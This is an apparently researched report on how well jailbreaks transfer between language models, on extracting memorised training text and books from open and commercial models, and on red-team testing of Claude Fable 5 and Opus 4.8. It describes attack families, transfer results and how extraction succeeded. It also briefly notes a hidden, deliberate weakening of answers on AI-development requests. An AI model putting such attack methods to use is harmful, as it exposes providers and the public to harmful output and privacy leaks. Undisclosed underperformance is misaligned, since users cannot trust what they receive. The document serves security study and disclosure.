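Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same source models and tried the resulting strings on a wider range of targets. They worked with 13 open-weight models, whose behaviour no provider could change during the experiment. As MLCommons did later, they compared each model's answers with and without the attack, and they reported the increase in the success rate, counting any decrease as zero. They also used a stricter judge, Llama-Guard, which is a model trained to recognise harmful content. They say the earlier work had looked for set phrases in the answers.

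The strings worked on some of the other models and failed on many. On average, they did not increase harmful answers from Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to copy examples of good answers were much easier to attack, even when they refused harmful requests without the strings about as reliably. Such refusals are therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a transferred jailbreak.

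Meade and colleagues then ran the search on the more robust models themselves, in case those produced stronger attacks. Transfer was still inconsistent. Strings developed on either Llama2-7B-Chat or Llama2-13B-Chat, a larger model from the same family, did not work reliably on the other. Many strings barely worked even on the model they were developed on. Those developed on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points, or three extra harmful answers in 75 attempts (three strings, each tried on 25 requests).

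These results are consistent with the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from either result, because OpenAI could have blocked such strings without announcing it, and outsiders did not know what filters and hidden instructions OpenAI used with the models. Their work refutes the idea that a string found on one model will usually work on others, but it covers only one type of attack, and handwritten jailbreaks may transfer differently.

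Attacks that use images appear to transfer even less. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. They attacked 30 of the models one at a time, generating images that made the model answer harmful requests. Each image worked only on the model it was made for. They then made single images that jailbroke eight models at once, but those failed on every model outside the group, even when the models shared major components.

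Schaeffer and colleagues had some success transferring attacks, but only between near-identical models. They attacked one of four models that had started from the same components and differed only in some of their training data. The harmfulness of the other three models' answers, as scored by Claude 3 Opus, rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. In another test, they made an image to attack a model partway through its training and tried it on later versions. By the end of the longest training run, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the 30% the model scored without an attack.

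The additional training removed most of the attack's effect, even though it was not intended as a repair. A hosted model can therefore stop being vulnerable to a jailbreak that nobody at the company has noticed.

Images made for eight close relatives of a target worked well on the target, with one exception, a model that had the same starting components as the others but was trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues could not define how similar two models must be for an attack to transfer, and they did not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. They tested only open models, so the study provides no success rate for commercial ones.

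### Similar models share weaknesses

The main contribution of Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, was a measure of how similar models are. They compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They argue that jailbreaks transfer because models that organise ordinary language in similar ways also have similar weaknesses.

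To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers produced partway through the computation. For every prompt they found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. Two models are similar if they pick the same neighbours:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either

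The score runs from 0 to 1. It depends only on harmless prompts, so it does not simply measure whether two models refuse the same things.

Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies from an existing collection to each of 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs. They collected ten answers to each input from each model, more than two million in all, and had a judge score every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten answers. They counted it as successful on the target model if any of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

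They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. No highly similar pair among the 380 source–target combinations had a low score, so similarity makes transfer predictable. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so transfer is still possible without similarity.

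The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, so this is weak evidence about much larger commercial models.

A correlation alone could have another cause, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models more alike by further training on mostly harmless material. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Transfer increased in all three pairs. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3.5, since training Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers would have made it more like GPT-3.5.

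The failures within the Llama 2 family do not necessarily contradict this account, because strength matters as well as similarity, and many of the strings that Meade and colleagues found were weak even on their source model. The two groups also measured different things. A high AUROC means that the strongest jailbreaks on one model are the most likely to work on another, but not that many of them will. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on a target and those ten had been the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be close to 1 even though almost none of the inputs had transferred.

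The clearest example of closely related models is an open model and its fine-tuned versions. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the internal representations of Llama2-7b-chat were enough to predict, with about 75% accuracy or more, whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not seen. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes a similar pattern for images that influence the choices of computer-use agents. Fine-tuned models largely inherited the original model's weakness, but the more fine-tuning had changed them, the less they inherited it.

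A finder who cannot test every product can use these results to decide whom to warn first. A company that sells access to a fine-tuned open model is probably exposed to jailbreaks of the original. It is less clear whether a company that trained its own model from scratch is exposed, but some dissimilar models also shared jailbreaks, so a strong and dangerous jailbreak is worth reporting to the other major providers too.

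### Measurements from 2026

The idea that jailbreaks transfer easily from open to hosted models still circulates. The summary of CyberScoop's 24 September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, refers to jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson runs the testing company Gray Swan AI and teaches at Carnegie Mellon. The summary doesn't identify the research, but it is probably the 2023 paper, which Fredrikson co-wrote with Zou. "Straight" describes that paper's GPT-3.5 results fairly, but not its Claude 2 results.

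Several groups measured attacks on newer models in 2026 and found large differences between hosted systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applied a random search and an expert-guided one to products from four companies. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, which is a lower bar than working across many areas. The searches found numerous universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A universal jailbreak of one hosted product is therefore weak evidence that another product has one.

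Resistance also changes between versions of the same product. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but it found at least as many on the newer version in each of the other four areas. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one kind of single-attempt attack on Claude models succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Testing only Fable 5 would have led someone to badly underestimate the attack's success rate on Fable 5.1.

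An attacking program can transfer to other models even when the specific texts it produces do not. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a model trained to produce prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra also had some success against six other models. This complicates comparisons, because training an attacker on one model may make that model look weaker than its rivals. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, was trained on Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution in comparing Shade's results across developers.

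Outsiders can seldom check such figures on a new model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) points out that most groups withhold their attacking programs and code for fear of misuse, so nobody else can rerun the attacks when the next model appears. Zou and colleagues made the opposite choice. Withholding the tools means that fewer people can misuse them, but it also prevents others from checking a 2026 claim the way Meade and colleagues checked the 2023 one.

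None of these studies measured how often jailbreaks developed on open weights work on current hosted products. The attack by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. worked on both gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini, which shows that such transfer still happened in 2025, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens. The percentages from 2023 describe models that their makers have since replaced, so they are not reliable estimates of the risk to products on sale today.

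### A bare model and a complete system

Many tests cover only the bare model, without the safety classifiers that a product adds. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested whether 28 jailbreaks made five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, worse at answering biology questions. The most capable model answered almost as well under nearly all of the attacks as it did without them. But the classifiers in Anthropic's products blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks.

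To succeed against a complete system, a jailbreak has to pass each layer in turn:

chance of success = chance that the request passes the first classifier × chance that the model then complies × chance that the answer passes the last classifier

Suppose that a jailbreak works on the bare model 80% of the time, that a first classifier lets through 5% of the jailbreak requests, and that a second lets through 20% of the resulting answers. The jailbreak would then succeed against the whole system 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time, so the 80% result would overstate the risk to the public a hundredfold. In a real system, each rate must be measured on the attempts that passed the layer before it, and testing the model alone provides only the 80% figure.

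The bare-model result is still worth reporting to the provider, because a classifier can fail and some customers may use the model through a route that has fewer filters, as Claude's API apparently did in 2023. Zou and colleagues doubted that filters would hold for long, since attackers in image recognition had learned to defeat the detector and the model together. Angell and colleagues recommend filters anyway, because a company can inspect and upgrade a classifier without retraining the model. Both points are sound, and both are reasons why the provider should know which of its defences a jailbreak gets past and which one is stopping it.

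### How to judge whether a jailbreak transfers

A researcher who has found a jailbreak on one open-weight model can assess its reach in five steps.

1. **Try it on several open-weight models with different origins.** Success on a fine-tuned copy of the source is to be expected and says little about anything else. Success on models from unrelated developers is a better reason to suspect that hosted products are affected. The report should list the failures too, since a jailbreak that worked on two models out of thirteen is a different finding from one that worked on two out of two.

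2. **Use requests that played no part in finding it.** Zou and colleagues did this, but the new requests must also be different in kind. Meade and colleagues found that 25 of the requests in AdvBench contained the word "bomb", so a string developed on some of them might succeed on the others merely because they were so alike. They used a more varied selection and added four other sets of harmful requests.

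3. **Ask the same requests without the jailbreak.** Koala-7B, one of the models that Meade and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to 32% of plain AdvBench requests, so an attack with a 35% success rate would have achieved almost nothing. The researcher should allow the same number of tries and use the same judge in both conditions. A judge that counts every answer other than a refusal as a success will exaggerate transfer, as Angell and colleagues found in their own experiments. Negative differences, like those in the MLCommons benchmark, belong in the report as well. A few harmless requests in the same form would reveal whether the model simply rejects anything that looks like a jailbreak.

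4. **Test the product itself, where its terms permit.** Only this shows what the whole system does. The researcher should record the date, the exact model name, the settings, the number of attempts, and whether the test used the website or the API. Where the terms forbid such tests, the better course is to send the jailbreak privately to the provider, which can run it with each layer switched on and off and learn more than an outsider could.

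5. **Limit the claim to the version tested.** "This jailbreak works on Claude" is too broad when Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ so widely. A defensible claim would give the number of new requests that succeeded on a named version, through a named interface, on a stated date, beside the number that succeeded without the jailbreak.

A negative result needs the same caveats. A test on one day may fail by chance, because the provider changed something on its servers, or because a filter blocks only that exact wording. The next attacker may also be more skilled than the tester. On the two products where *AI Security Leaderboard* found universal jailbreaks, expert guidance found roughly ten times as many as random search. When a strong jailbreak of an open model fails on a hosted one, the finder should still tell the provider privately before publishing the text, so that the provider can test variants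 of the jailbreak and check the next version of the model before release.

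## Memorised text: from open weights to ChatGPT and other products

Evidence for a jailbreak usually depends on a human or automated judge deciding whether an answer is harmful enough to count. It is easier to prove that a model has repeated its training text, because anyone with a copy of the original can compare the two word for word. This can be done for a closed product without the company's help. Memorisation also matters in itself to people whose contact details ended up in training data and to authors whose books did.

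A model has memorised a passage from its training text if some prompt makes it reproduce that passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two tests for this. In the ordinary test, the tester gives the model the words that come just before a passage in the training text and checks whether it continues with the passage. In the harder test, which the paper calls extraction, the tester works as an attacker would, without access to the training data.

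### Checking open models

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, began with nine open models whose developers had published the training data as well as the weights. They gave each model random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and searched the training data for matches. A match had to be exact and at least 50 tokens long, or about 38 words. They chose this length after checking for overlaps between the training data and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

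Between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's output was copied. Earlier researchers had confirmed only about 600 memorised passages in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, because they had to search the web for each candidate by hand. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the existing techniques had been producing far more training text than anyone had been able to recognise, so the research had been limited mainly by the difficulty of checking the output.

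Neither test found all the memorised text, even with the training data available. In a sample of training passages for GPT-Neo 6B, the ordinary test identified 5,010 as memorised. Extraction recovered only 1,799 of these, after hundreds of billions of tokens of output, but it found 618 that the ordinary test missed.

### Why ChatGPT seemed safe

OpenAI had not published the weights or training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues first adapted the test they had used on the open models and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of it, about 10,000 tokens or at most 200 passages, matched known web text. This was the lowest rate of any model in the study.

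There was already reason to doubt this result, because a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, copied text at more than 40 times that rate. The team then found a kind of input that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style, and copied text appeared about 150 times as often as before. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and the personal details of dozens of people.

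The first test had failed because a chatbot answers a message instead of continuing it, and because OpenAI had probably trained ChatGPT not to recite its training data. The result therefore showed how ChatGPT usually behaves, but little about what its weights contained. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this by running the ordinary test on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced. Given the opening of each passage, ChatGPT completed the remaining 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the sister model.

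The mistake came from the type of input. The sample was already large, at 50 million tokens, and a larger one would not have corrected it. Wide use had not exposed the flaw either. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the team's post about the work, cites OpenAI's figure of 100 million weekly users and adds that, as far as the researchers could tell, no user had noticed how often ChatGPT could emit training text.

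### Matching the output against the web

To check ChatGPT's output without OpenAI's data, the team combined four public collections of training text into a searchable set of nine terabytes. According to the post, this text was online before OpenAI created ChatGPT, so it could not have been copied from ChatGPT. Some of the matches were long strings of random characters, such as a bitcoin address, that ChatGPT could not have produced by chance.

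The web collection left out much of what OpenAI had used, so the count is a minimum. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 on the web, but only 70 of them were in their collection. With a 200-gigabyte collection, they would have found less than a fifth of the matches.

Nasr and colleagues' estimate of the total is much less certain. A standard statistical method gave at least 1.5 million memorised 50-token sequences. They thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes ChatGPT would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo. Of the recovered passages, 93% had turned up only once, which shows that the search was far from complete.

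The paper prints the 100 longest passages, which readers can look up. This is a useful safeguard because most of the researchers worked for one of OpenAI's competitors.

### What happened during the 90 days

The post and the paper give these dates for 2023:

- **11 July:** Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely while he was working on a different project.
- **31 July:** The team compared the output with a public data set and found long copied passages.
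- **Early August:** Other researchers posted about the same behaviour online, but did not realise that the text came from training data.
- **30 August:** The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper.
- **28 November:** The team published, after the customary 90 days.

The strange behaviour was already public when OpenAI received the draft, so the embargo could only keep people from learning what it meant. That still had some value, because someone looking for private data would have had little reason to pursue what looked like nonsense. But the episode supports Google Project Zero's argument that anyone who finds a flaw should assume others will find it too.

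The paper thanks OpenAI for working with the team to mitigate the flaw but does not say what the company changed. Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data* reports that OpenAI either retrained the model or added a filter. The article seems to have taken this from the team's post, which mentions both only as examples of what a company could do. The same post distinguishes blocking an exploit from fixing a vulnerability. OpenAI could block one kind of input quite easily, but the memorised text would remain in the weights and another input might bring it out. Waiting longer than 90 days would not have changed that, so the decision to publish was reasonable.

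The team also sent drafts to the developers of the open models, including GPT-Neo, Falcon, Mistral and LLaMA. Because the weights were already released, the findings could help only with the developers' next models. Removing duplicate documents from the training data, one obvious remedy, had reduced memorisation only slightly in the Pythia models. As far as the team knew, the attack on ChatGPT was not a concern for other providers, because it had not worked on any other commercial model they tried.

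### Books in open-weight models

Average rates can hide memorisation too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation separately for 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers, including Meta, had used for training.

They worked through each book in overlapping windows of 100 tokens. The first 50 served as the prompt, and from the weights they calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50 exactly:

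probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the correct previous tokens. The product shrinks quickly. If each of the 50 tokens has a 90% probability, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. At that threshold, someone sampling answers would need about a thousand tries on average to get the passage. With the weights, they could calculate this probability directly from a single run.

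Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta, and most of the 200 books were close to that low end. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Understanding AI that his team had expected one or two percent and that the variation was the first surprise (*Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*, 2025). The 42% in that headline comes from an earlier version of the study and is close to the current figure, 43%, for passages that Llama would reproduce at least half the time.

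A test like this could produce false positives, so the researchers also tried it where memorisation should have been impossible. They ran it on Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and on the Llama models using four books published after their training data ended. Phi 4 appeared to have memorised four short passages in one book, but these were famous quotations, including passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. In one of the new books, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold. The positive results are therefore very strong evidence of memorisation.

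The negative results are weaker evidence because they depend on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from its first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. A model that has memorised a book in pieces cannot necessarily recite it from start to finish. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B more than 100,000 times in May 2025.

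### Books in four commercial products

Commercial products have refusals and filters meant to prevent this kind of copying, and outsiders can't calculate the probability of a whole passage from the weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore had to rely on the text the products returned. In August and September 2025, they tested four products on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. They supplied a short piece of each book's opening and measured how much of the rest they could recover.

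They counted only long stretches of nearly identical text, at least 100 words each and in the right order:

share recovered = words in matching stretches ÷ words in the book

The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Product | Jailbreak used | Share recovered | Longest stretch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
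| Grok 3 (xAI) | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The costs exclude the search for a jailbreak, which took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 cost the least because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

Ahmed and colleagues also recovered almost all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. But in most of their experiments, they recovered no more than 10% of a book. They warn against using the results to rank the companies, because they chose different settings for each product and usually report the best single run. The table does show that Google's and xAI's products reproduced long stretches of a copyrighted novel without a jailbreak.

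The researchers didn't know what the four companies had trained on. They argued that a product could produce thousands of words of a particular novel in order, from a sentence or two of prompt, only if it had memorised them. As a control they used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of the products could continue it. Cooper and colleagues had more controls, but long matches need less support than 50-token ones. The matches don't show where a company got its copy. They also prove only that the recovered passages were in the training data, and for most of the books those passages are much less than the whole text.

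### The notice to the four companies

Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. The first three acknowledged the report, and the paper mentions no reply from xAI. On 29 November, the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. This may have had nothing to do with the report, since companies regularly retire old models. Customers may also still have been able to use the model through the API, which the team had used for its tests.

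When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the products. The disclosure statement does not name them, so readers can't tell which companies had acted. The researchers published in January 2026 anyway. Withholding the result would have protected few people, because there are easier ways to pirate a book, as Cooper and colleagues had remarked about open models.

The team also found a good way to publish evidence without publishing the forbidden material. It printed only short excerpts from protected books, but released full comparisons of Claude's output with *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright in the United States, so anyone can check those two examples. A researcher who finds a jailbreak could similarly demonstrate it on a harmless request that the product also refuses, although this would not prove that the jailbreak works on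 dangerous requests.

### Proving a claim about a closed product

These studies succeeded partly because they tested claims narrow enough to measure, such as "this output contains 50 consecutive tokens from an older web page", rather than broad claims that are hard to test, such as "ChatGPT leaks private data". Ahmed and colleagues were equally strict when this lowered their results. They recorded a score of zero when GPT-4.1 wrote scenes that shared characters and events with *A Game of Thrones* but used different wording.

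The proof also needs a reliable record of the right answer (ground truth) from outside the company. For memorised text, that record is the book or web page, which must be older than the model. Many other claims about hosted systems have no such record. For example, if a chatbot prints its supposed hidden instructions, the text may be accurate or invented, and usually only the provider can tell which. An outsider should therefore report such a finding as something for the provider to confirm.

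Failure to find copied text is much harder to interpret. It may mean that the model never memorised the text, that a filter blocked it, or that the tester used the wrong prompt. Ahmed and colleagues could not extract *The Duchess War*, a novel from Books3, from any of the four products, and their experiment doesn't show why. For GPT-4.1, they also tried a more intensive procedure, which used more of each book's own text in the prompts, and recovered more than they had with the original one. Recovering 4% of a book with one procedure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has memorised only 4% of it.

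*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training that did not include those books. Further training on artificial text had almost no such effect, which suggests that the models had already memorised the books. The paper also reports that the three models had memorised the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. A finder who proves memorisation in one company's model therefore has good reason to notify the other companies.

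Failing to extract text from a model does not prove that the text is absent, and this distinction has legal consequences. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two American rulings on training with copyrighted books, both judges observed that the authors had not produced convincing evidence of copied output. This did not establish that the models contained no copies. However, the test of open-weight models found almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a book by one of those authors, Richard Kadrey. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over memorised works, as reported in The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word*, and OpenAI has appealed. Such cases depend on the particular work and model, so the success with Harry Potter and the failure with *Sandman Slim* cannot settle the question for other books.

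## Testing a closed system through its interface: Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Anyone can check copied text against the original book, but there is no reference text for checking whether an answer is harmful. Someone testing a hosted system for jailbreaks therefore has to decide what counts as harmful, allow for successes the test missed, and find out which model wrote each answer. All three problems arose in a large test of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

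### 7,826 harmful requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Fable 5. Franco heads the security laboratory of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which has no connection with Anthropic. The laboratory accessed both models through an API and saw only the text they returned. The first version of the paper appeared on 15 June 2026 under the study's subtitle, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*.

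The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse. There were four families of automated attack:

- **Tree search:** an attacking model tries several rewordings of a request and develops the most promising ones over as many as three rounds.
- **Iterative refinement:** an attacking model rewrites a request after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel conversations.
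- **Persuasion:** an attacking model rewords the request without seeing how the target responds.
- **Fixed templates:** a program alters the request in one of six standard ways.

The attacking model was an open-weight model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attacks makes its target look safer than it is. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. Even a model that Owiredu-Ashley had trained to write attacks refused three times, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of Gemini's apparent resistance was due to attacks that never took place.

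In September, Franco had a new panel of judges reassess the apparent successes. The table gives the share of attempts that each panel confirmed as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 4.8, September | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% |
| Persuasion | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% |
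| Fixed templates | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Confirmed harmful answers | 1,620 | 1,315 | 702 | 620 |

The success rates in the first two rows are per search, and each search may involve dozens of messages. The figures for iterative refinement are incomplete because that attack covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped it.

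Success rates varied widely between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. In the September figures, tree search succeeded with 11.4% of cyberattack requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.6% of those to Fable 5. For child safety, the rates were 18.6% for Opus 4.8 and 10.2% for Fable 5. Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on misinformation.

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is true for an attacker who would accept a harmful answer to any of thousands of requests. But an attacker usually wants one particular answer, and about 95% of the searches against Fable 5 failed.

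The study prints some of the original harmful requests and the first words of the answers but omits the usable details. It mentions no advance notice to Anthropic. The attacks came from published research, and the laboratory's testing program is open source, so Anthropic would mainly have learned from a notice which categories were weakest.

### How many successes survived a second judgment

During the attacks, a fast model scored each answer, and the program used the scores to choose which rewordings to pursue. Such a scorer tends to give high scores to answers that begin helpfully, even if they contain nothing dangerous, so Franco sent every apparent success to a separate panel.

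The June panel had three models and decided by majority. One of them approved 99–100% of the answers it judged, so one vote from either of the others was enough for a majority. The September panel had five models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, and at least four had to agree. It also judged answers from Fable 5.1, which Franco had tested in the meantime.

Franco's second panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 apparent successes, or about 47%. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, the published figures imply a share of about 37%. The panel confirmed between 54% and 60% of the apparent successes against these two models when the attack was tree search or persuasion. For iterative refinement, it confirmed only 15.5% on Opus 4.8 and 29.6% on Fable 5.

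The effect on the results can be very large. The 333 confirmed successes of iterative refinement on Opus 4.8 were 15.5% of those the scorer had flagged:

apparent successes = 333 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 2,150

apparent success rate = 2,150 ÷ 4,346 attempts ≈ 49%

Without the second judgment, the study would have reported a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.7%.

Fable 5's rate also depends on the rule for combining the judges' votes. For tree search and persuasion together, it is 4.45% if one judge's vote is enough, 2.72% if four must agree, and 0.82% if all five must. Chance adds much less uncertainty, since with 15,652 attempts the margin of error on 2.72% is only about a quarter of a percentage point. A bigger test would not settle the main question of what counts as harmful. But Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under every rule.

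The panel could only remove false successes. It never saw answers that the first scorer had wrongly passed as safe, so the counts may be too low. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. In a small manual check of Fable 5.1's answers, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied the forbidden material. A judge that read only the first lines would have wrongly marked these answers safe.

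### Which model answered

Fable 5 has safety classifiers that screen requests about cyberattacks, biology and some other subjects. When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 may answer instead of Fable 5, which is called fallback. Anthropic said at launch that fallback would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but testers who send dangerous requests trigger it far more often.

When a request to Fable 5 is flagged in Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically. Through the API, a flagged request returns an empty refusal unless the customer has switched fallback on, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A tester who overlooks this can wrongly attribute to Fable 5 a harmful answer that Opus 4.8 wrote or a refusal that came from a classifier.

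Franco does not say whether fallback was on. The results suggest that it was off, but they don't prove it. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had been answering flagged requests, many of those attempts would have received a response, and Fable 5's results would have shown some of Opus 4.8's weakness on cyberattacks.

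The empty replies also affect the comparison between the models. Leaving them out gives the success rate among attempts that drew an answer:

| Attack | Opus 4.8, all attempts | Opus 4.8, answered only | Fable 5, all attempts | Fable 5, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 10.13% | 5.02% | 9.74% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 3.07% | 0.42% | 0.69% |

For tree search, most of Fable 5's advantage disappears. Franco infers that Fable 5 did better mainly because it declined to engage more often. That may be right, but the requests Fable 5 answered may have been milder than those it met with an empty reply, so the two models may not have answered similar sets of requests. For someone worried about harm to the public, the rate over all attempts is the better measure, because an empty reply is as good as a refusal.

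Neither rate describes an application with automatic fallback. Suppose an attacker sends such an application 100 cyberattack requests, the classifiers pass 90 of them to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 gives harmful answers to 11.4% of those, as in the tree-search results. Opus 4.8 would then write about ten harmful answers that the application presents as Fable 5's. These would add less to the attacker's capabilities than answers from Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, which is why Anthropic uses this arrangement. But if a report named only Fable 5, Anthropic's engineers would investigate the wrong model.

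Ordinary benchmarks run into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs for it.

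The API response names the model that answered and marks the point of a handover. But after a conversation has fallen back once, Anthropic may send its later messages straight to the substitute model for about an hour without marking a new handover, so a tester has to check the model's name on every turn.

Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), automatically records both the model requested and the model that answered, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. It can also stop a test when a model refuses. Otherwise a refusal usually scores zero, the same as failing the task. Inspect's fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API, and Inspect ignores it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the same test can produce different results depending on the service used.

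### Silent changes and substituted models

A tester can rely on these labels only if the provider discloses every substitution. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic deliberately made its answers to some requests about developing advanced language models less effective. The company had mentioned this policy in a technical document, but nothing in an answer showed that it had been limited. Willison recounts that, after protests, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

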